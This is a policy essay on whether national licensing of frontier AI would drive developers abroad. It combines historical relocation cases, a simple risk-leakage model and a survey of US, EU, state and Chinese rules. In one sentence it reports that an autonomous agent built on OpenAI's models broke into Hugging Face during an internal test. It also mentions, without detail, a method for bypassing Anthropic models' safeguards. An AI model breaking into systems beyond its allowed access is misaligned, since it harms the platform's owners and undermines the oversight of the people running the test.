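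Frontier AI companies hired many more people as they grew, so their founding teams understate how many people a frontier programme needs. DeepSeek is a better guide. Its main papers from 2024 and early 2025 list about 200 contributors. A study from Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of those it could trace had never left China to study or work, and about a quarter had spent time at American institutions. DeepSeek therefore came close to the frontier with a few hundred people and without recruiting a large group from an American developer.

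These examples are all successes, so they make starting again look easier than it is. Inflection and Adept also had experienced founders and plenty of money, but neither had caught up with the leading developers when Microsoft and Amazon, respectively, hired away their leaders and much of their staff in 2024. Both startups were in the United States, close to investors and data centres. Groups starting again in a country with fewer investors and data centres would probably fail more often.

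A few hundred experienced people with enough money and compute could plausibly rebuild a programme near the frontier in about two years, though this is a rough judgement based on a handful of companies. If American frontier developers employed 5,000 technical staff between them and a new programme needed 200, only 4% would have to leave. This could happen even if a survey found that 90% of researchers planned to stay. However, all 200 would have to choose the same place, and they would have to include people who knew how to run very large training jobs.

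Researchers who left would also have to work from memory. Redwood doubts that what they remembered would be enough to compete with their former companies, which would still have the weights, code and records of failed experiments. Anthropic's founders did manage to compete with OpenAI after leaving it, but a leading model needed far less compute then, and they could rent American chips. A group that went abroad to avoid an American licence would need much more compute than they did, and the US government could refuse to let anyone supply it.

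## How much risk reduction a national AI licence would lose

In each of the six earlier cases, people worried about losing something that AI developers also depend on, though none of the restrictions closely matches an AI licence. The table summarises what moved.

| Case | What moved | How much | How fast | What held the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cells (US) | A few scientists | A brief rise in emigration, not statistically significant | Two years | Private and state funding |
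| Genetic engineering (Germany and the EU) | One headquarters and some research jobs | About 7% of BASF Plant Science's workforce | More than ten years | Local scientists and existing laboratories |
| Clinical trials (US) | Early human trials | About 10% of the US share of Phase 1 trials, for all reasons | Ten years | The American market |
| Encryption (US) | Software development | A few known companies, total unknown | Several years | A legal home market, and export rules that covered Americans working abroad |
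| Bitcoin mining (China) | Machines | Roughly all of the lost mining | One year | Little, though some miners continued covertly |
| Cryptocurrency exchanges (several countries) | Legal seats | Some of the largest exchanges, no full count | Days to months | Customers and banks |

These figures are not directly comparable. The bitcoin figure is an estimated leakage rate, while the others describe people, jobs, trials or companies, and some include moves unrelated to the restriction.

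Like bitcoin mining, AI training can be done anywhere with enough power and an internet connection. However, AI data centres cost much more to build, and AI chips, unlike mining machines, are subject to export controls.

AI researchers are as sought-after as stem-cell scientists were. Most stem-cell scientists stayed in the United States because they could do the same work there with funding from other sources. AI researchers would not have that option, because a licence would apply regardless of who funded the work. A few hundred of them might be enough to start a rival programme abroad. Large AI companies also resemble BASF, which already had foreign laboratories and could move projects to them one at a time.

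A developer can train a model in one country and sell it in another because training, like an early drug trial, happens before any sale. A finished model is as easy to copy across a border as encryption software. An AI company could also register in a new country, as an exchange does, but it would still need American customers, investors and banks.

### A simple model of the loss

The loss from relocation depends on how much work leaves, how much foreign rivals expand and how dangerous the work is abroad. The model below combines these factors using invented numbers, because nobody has measured them for AI.

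Set the risk from AI development at home, before the licence, at 1. After the licence takes effect:

- a share *q* of the activity stops;
- a share *m* moves abroad;
- the rest stays, and the licence's conditions cut its risk per unit by a fraction *s*;
- foreign rivals expand by *b*, measured as a share of the original home activity;
- each unit of this additional activity abroad carries *r* times the risk of a unit at home without the licence, so *r* is the relative risk abroad.

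If nobody moved and foreign rivals did not expand, the licence would remove *s*(1 − *q*) + *q* of the risk. With *s* = 0.4 and *q* = 0.1, this is 0.36 + 0.10 = 0.46, so the licence would nearly halve the risk.

Relocation and foreign expansion then take back:

*s*·*m* + *b* + (*r* − 1)(*m* + *b*)

Here *s*·*m* is the safety improvement the departing developers would have made if they had stayed, and *b* is the foreign rivals' expansion. The remaining term, (*r* − 1)(*m* + *b*), is the extra danger of doing all this work abroad instead of at home.

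| | Few leave | Some leave | Many leave |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Share that moves abroad (*m*) | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Expansion by foreign rivals (*b*) | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Relative risk abroad (*r*) | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Risk reduction lost | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Loss as a share of 0.46 | 9% | 39% | 130% |
| Total risk (1.00 without a licence) | 0.58 | 0.72 | 1.14 |

If a fifth of the work leaves, the licence's risk reduction falls by 0.08 because the departing developers do not become safer, 0.05 because rivals expand and 0.05 because work abroad is more dangerous. The licence still cuts total risk by 28%. If half the work leaves for much less careful countries, total risk is 14% higher than with no licence.

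For an American licence, the "few leave" column is a reasonable guide to departures in the first year or so, because developers could not quickly replace their data centres and would need American permission to take their chips abroad. A smaller country has less control over chips and cloud computing, so departures under a strict licence there could be closer to the "many leave" column. The size of the country has less effect on foreign rivals, who can expand whether or not domestic developers can move.

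The relative risk abroad, *r*, has a large effect and is the hardest value to estimate. In the "some leave" column, halving departures to 0.1 lowers the loss from 39% to 26%. Raising *r* from 1.2 to 2 instead increases the loss to 83%. An American developer that moved to Canada might keep the same staff and safety practices, which would put *r* near 1. A group that left to avoid safety tests, or a rival with weak security, could have a much higher *r*.

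### When a licence would be worse than none

Departures alone cannot make a licence worse than having no licence. If foreign rivals do not expand and work is as dangerous abroad as it was at home, the licence loses only *s*·*m*. Even if every developer that did not stop moved abroad (*m* = 0.9), the loss would be 0.36, and the licence would still remove the 0.10 that came from work that stopped.

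Total risk rises only if foreign rivals expand or the work becomes more dangerous abroad. In the "many leave" column, the licence raises total risk once *r* exceeds about 1.27. The threshold is 2.3 in the "some leave" column and 7 in the "few leave" column. If *r* stayed at 1 while half the work left, total risk would rise only if foreign rivals expanded by more than 26% of the original home activity.

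For a ban, the share of risk reduction lost is the leakage rate multiplied by the relative risk abroad. This formula overstates the loss for a licence, because a licence also makes the remaining work safer. When some developers leave, activity falls by 0.30 at home and rises by 0.25 abroad, a leakage rate of 83%. Multiplying this by the relative risk abroad, 1.2, gives a loss of 100%, which would mean the licence achieved nothing. Risk actually falls by 0.28, because the 70% of the work that stays at home is 40% less dangerous.

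The loss would probably grow over time, as it did after China's mining ban. Suppose a licence produced the results in the three columns in three successive years. It would reduce risk by 0.42 in the first year and 0.28 in the second, then increase it by 0.14 in the third, for a total reduction of 0.56. Without relocation, the total reduction would have been 1.38, so relocation would eliminate 59% of the licence's benefit. A government could avoid the third-year increase by using the first two years to agree on similar rules with other countries. But if AI becomes more dangerous each year, the third year matters more than the first, and a simple total overstates the licence's benefit.

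### If risks do not add up

The model adds together the risks from different developers, which is a good approximation when each developer has a small, independent chance of causing a disaster. If ten developers each have a 1% chance, the chance of at least one disaster is 9.6%, close to the 10% that addition gives.

Counting departures is much less informative when some developers pose more risk than others. Suppose nine careful developers each pose a risk of 1% and a careless one poses a risk of 11%, about 20% in total. A licence that halved every developer's risk would remove ten percentage points. If the careless developer moved abroad and carried on as before, the licence would remove only 4.5. The departure of one developer in ten would therefore eliminate 55% of the licence's benefit. The model gives the same figure if *m* is the share of risk that moves abroad instead of the share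 of companies. A careless developer may also be the most likely to leave, because a licence would require it to change the most.

In an extreme case, the risk depends only on the least careful developer. If one company released a model that helped terrorists make a pathogen, stricter rules for its competitors would not prevent the attack. But if the least careful developer was already foreign, a national licence could do little about that risk even if nobody moved abroad.

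A race between developers could also increase risk without any relocation, because a developer may test less when a rival is close behind. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* reports that a Commerce Department analysis put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind the American frontier in May 2026. If a licensing review delayed each new American model by three months in total and Chinese developers kept their pace, that lead would shrink by more than a third. It would shrink less if Chinese developers learn from American models, because later American releases would then slow Chinese developers too.

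Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a "surgical pause" designed around such a lead. If Western developers were about to build dangerous AI and China was two years behind, they could stop for just under two years, spend the time on safety and still finish first. But perhaps nobody would know how long the lead was or when dangerous AI was about to arrive. A licence that delays only models that fail a safety test would use up less of the lead than a general pause, provided the tests identify the right models.

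*Regulate or Compete?* (2023) argued that the United States was far enough ahead to adopt safety rules even if they slowed innovation, partly because chip controls would hold China back. It also noted that the Chinese government was willing to restrict its own technology companies. An eight-month lead makes the first argument weaker, but foreign governments' own rules still limit how freely their developers can expand.

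### The dispute over national limits

Critics of national limits expect a lot of work to move abroad and foreign developers to be less careful. Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, considers a pause that some Western countries adopt and others reject. Belrose expects illegal laboratories in the countries with a pause to keep working on hardware rented elsewhere. The least safety-conscious researchers would join companies abroad, perhaps by working remotely. Foreign governments would encourage AI investment while their competitors were paused.

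Some of these predictions fit later events. Chinese developers have rented large numbers of chips in Malaysia while keeping their engineers in China, and Austria suggested bringing Anthropic to Europe after an American restriction. There is much less evidence that the least careful people leave first. The stem-cell studies, for example, show who moved but not how careful they were.

Belrose also assumes that AI would keep improving in countries without a pause, but at a "somewhat reduced pace". On that assumption, a national pause would slow AI worldwide, and the danger in this argument comes mainly from who would do the work rather than how much of it would continue. In the model, this means a high *r*.

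A licence should drive away fewer developers than a pause, because those who meet its conditions can continue. The difference disappears if nobody can meet them. When the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026 because of a method for bypassing their safeguards, the company said that no developer could currently make a model perfectly resistant to such methods. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments" (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*). Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but a licensing authority that demanded perfect safeguards would in effect impose a ban.

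Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation* treats the effect of American regulation as an open question. The answer depends on, among other things, how much the rules slow developers down, how far behind foreign developers are, how well the United States can deny them chips and cloud computing, and how much safer American developers are. Stein-Perlman considers it particularly important whether American law can reach foreign developers and whether an American company can "effectively move" to another country. Moving to Canada would count, so a developer would not have to go to China.

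The effect of a licence also depends on how far leading developers already do what the rules would require. If they already run the required tests, a licence gives them little reason to leave but adds little safety. The more they would have to change their behaviour, the more safety the licence adds at home and the more reason they have to leave. A high *s* may therefore come with a high *m*, although the two are independent in the model.

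Stein-Perlman would avoid slowing the leading American developers much, and prefers measures that slow foreign developers, such as security standards and limits on sharing model weights. These measures could make *b* negative. If foreign activity fell by 0.05 in the "some leave" column instead of rising by 0.05, the loss would drop from 39% to 13%.

A licence could require developers to protect their model weights from theft. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. He suggests that Congress could make developers fix this before they train more powerful models. If theft is common, better security at home would also reduce the risk abroad.

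### How penalties affect the choice to leave

A developer facing a licence requirement can comply, break the law at home or leave. Suppose complying would cost it $1 billion and leaving would cost $4 billion, while breaking the law would carry a 20% chance of a $10 billion penalty, an expected cost of $2 billion. The developer would comply because that costs the least.

If stricter conditions raise the cost of complying to $3 billion, breaking the law becomes the cheapest choice. The government can raise the penalty to $25 billion, which makes the expected cost of breaking the law $5 billion, and the developer complies again. But if complying costs $6 billion, the higher penalty makes the developer leave. Heavier penalties at home therefore work only while complying is cheaper than leaving. Once it isn't, the government has to make leaving more expensive or the licence less burdensome.

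A government can make leaving less attractive by applying its law to foreign developers too, but differing national rules then divide the market. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) argues that governments must trade off this fragmentation against regulatory arbitrage, in which companies exploit differences between countries' rules. A developer with customers in ten countries could face ten sets of tests, some of them incompatible. Groups of countries with similar interests might agree on common rules, but Lancieri expects high stakes and conflicting interests to work against harmonisation and push governments towards isolation.

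### What a licence can bind

Belrose predicts that developers would rent hardware abroad, which would most weaken a law that covers only training inside the country. A government can also regulate the sale of finished models, cloud computing and chips.

The EU's AI Act regulates the sale of general-purpose models, wherever the developer is based, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion.

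The AI Act lets developers release a model without the Commission's approval, so it is not a licensing law. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model reaches 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, or once they know it will, so the Commission may learn about a large model before it goes on sale. But the Act does not cover pre-release research or developers that stay out of the European market.

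The government could refuse to approve a model for sale unless its developer had trained it securely and allowed inspections, even if the training took place abroad. This would resemble the FDA's conditions for foreign drug trials and have the same weakness. If a developer does not apply for approval, the authority may learn of a problem too late or never.

Controls on chips can stop a training run before it starts. Existing American controls on chip exports and rentals mainly target China, so officials would need different rules to enforce a domestic AI licence against a company that moved to a friendly country. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia plans to make some overseas cloud companies verify the location of their Nvidia chips. This would help officials check that a departing developer had not secretly obtained those chips.

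Chip policy also affects how much foreign rivals can expand. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had stopped shipments of its H200 chips to China. The United States would increase *b* if it licensed its own developers while supplying large numbers of chips to their Chinese competitors. A revised bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban the sale of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them.

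### Licensing proposals in the United States

The federal proposal closest to a licence is the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in late 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime in which developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee testing. The approval requirement would prevent developers from avoiding the law by moving abroad, provided the bill's final wording covers foreign companies that release models in the United States. Developers could still train a dangerous model and use it internally without approval, unless other parts of the law prevented this.

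The FRONTIER Act would not require advance approval, but it would cover more stages of the work. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A suspension could stop a dangerous project at an American laboratory before any sale. The power would be less useful against a laboratory abroad, because officials might not know about its work and could not physically stop it.

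The bill's Democratic sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, is revising it to include audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. The audits matter for relocation because a developer could gain a great deal from such a system without selling it, so a law that applied only to sales would miss it.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down some AI systems. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and whose operator earned at least $500 million from offering them to others in the previous year. Two days before the bill's sponsors introduced it, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The bill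 apparently would not cover this break-in, because it began during an internal test and involved an unreleased model.

The shutdown bill's penalties are also modest for the largest developers. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, so a year of maximum fines would be less than 1% of its value. Such a penalty alone would give a developer little reason to leave, but it might not be enough to make the developer obey.

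Other proposals differ widely in how much they would restrict:

- A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists. It is the proposal most exposed to Belrose's objections, because complying would mean stopping the work.
- Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework would require AI companies to get a federal charter, as national banks do, and would also require approval for high-risk systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that it does not define "AI company". A definition based on incorporation would let a company escape the charter by changing its legal seat.
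- Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill in September that would let the government block the release of unsafe models. The Next Web's *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (2026) says that companies could challenge a decision in federal court.
- Anthropic's own draft would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the model would have to threaten, in the near future, losses above $1 billion or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

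Anthropic's high threshold would exempt most models and give developers little reason to move. It would also make *q* small and perhaps *s* too, since the court order would apply only in an emergency. The draft's testing and outside reviews would probably change everyday behaviour more.

Wiblin thinks a binding AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56 seats. But President Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Wiblin expects that winning that much support might require a bill too weak to be very useful.

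### State laws and proposals

States have moved faster. California and New York have passed transparency and incident-reporting laws for frontier developers, and in July 2026 Illinois added a requirement for independent audits. None of these laws requires a licence.

The same laws suggest a developer gains little by moving from one state to another. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, as global companies did with the EU's privacy law. Developers are more likely to do this for audits and safety reports, which they can prepare once for every state, than for a state ban on releasing a particular model, because they could withdraw the model from that state and sell it in the others.

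California is considering stronger powers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*, reports that Anthropic wants the state's attorney general to be able to ask a court to pause a model that poses a near-term risk of catastrophe. The order could cover the model's release, its use inside the company or further work on it. In its own recommendations, OpenAI supported shutdown controls and in-house auditors but not court orders to block models. Given this disagreement, developers may also respond differently to a licence.

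The main designs leave different ways out:

| What the law binds | How a developer could avoid it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training inside the country | Rent chips abroad | No licence in force |
| Companies incorporated in the country | Move the legal seat | Jayapal's charter, depending on its definition |
| Release or sale | Leave the market, or use the model internally | MONITOR Act, EU AI Act |
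| Development and internal use at home | Move the work abroad | FRONTIER Act's emergency orders |
| Chips and cloud computing | Smuggle chips, use older ones or train more efficiently | US chip rule of November 2026 |

A law that combined several of these would be much harder to escape. For example, a developer that moved its training abroad to avoid an American inspection would still need approval to sell the model in the United States, and might be unable to get chips to train its next model. The law would have less effect on a foreign rival that had its own chips and never sold to Americans.

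### Whether any country licenses frontier training

No country appears to have required a licence specifically for training frontier AI models by December 2026. The federal bills in the United States were still proposals, and most of their approval requirements applied to releasing models.

The US government had nevertheless begun to control some releases. The June order restricted access to Anthropic's models but did not restrict training. The same month, the White House asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 model at first only to government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed, but according to Gold, it said such a process should not become "the long-term default". Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect turn the administration's current approach into law.

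These interventions resemble a licence for release, but they applied to particular companies and models, and the government could change its demands without passing a law. They therefore offer little evidence of how developers would respond to a permanent licence with published conditions. A company might stay through an 18-day restriction that it expects to negotiate away, as Anthropic did, but leave if it expected the restriction to last for years.

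China comes closer to a general licensing regime for release. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice, this works like a licence, because officials can keep a chatbot off the market until they are satisfied with its answers. The requirement depends on the service's audience and possible influence rather than on a threshold of computing power or capability.

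China's 2023 registration rules exempt companies and research institutions that develop generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. A Chinese laboratory can therefore train a model and use it internally without registering it under these rules. Chinese developers have stayed and kept releasing models under this system, but that is weak evidence of how developers would respond to a strict training licence. Most of them also need the Chinese market, and the Chinese government can stop founders from leaving the country.
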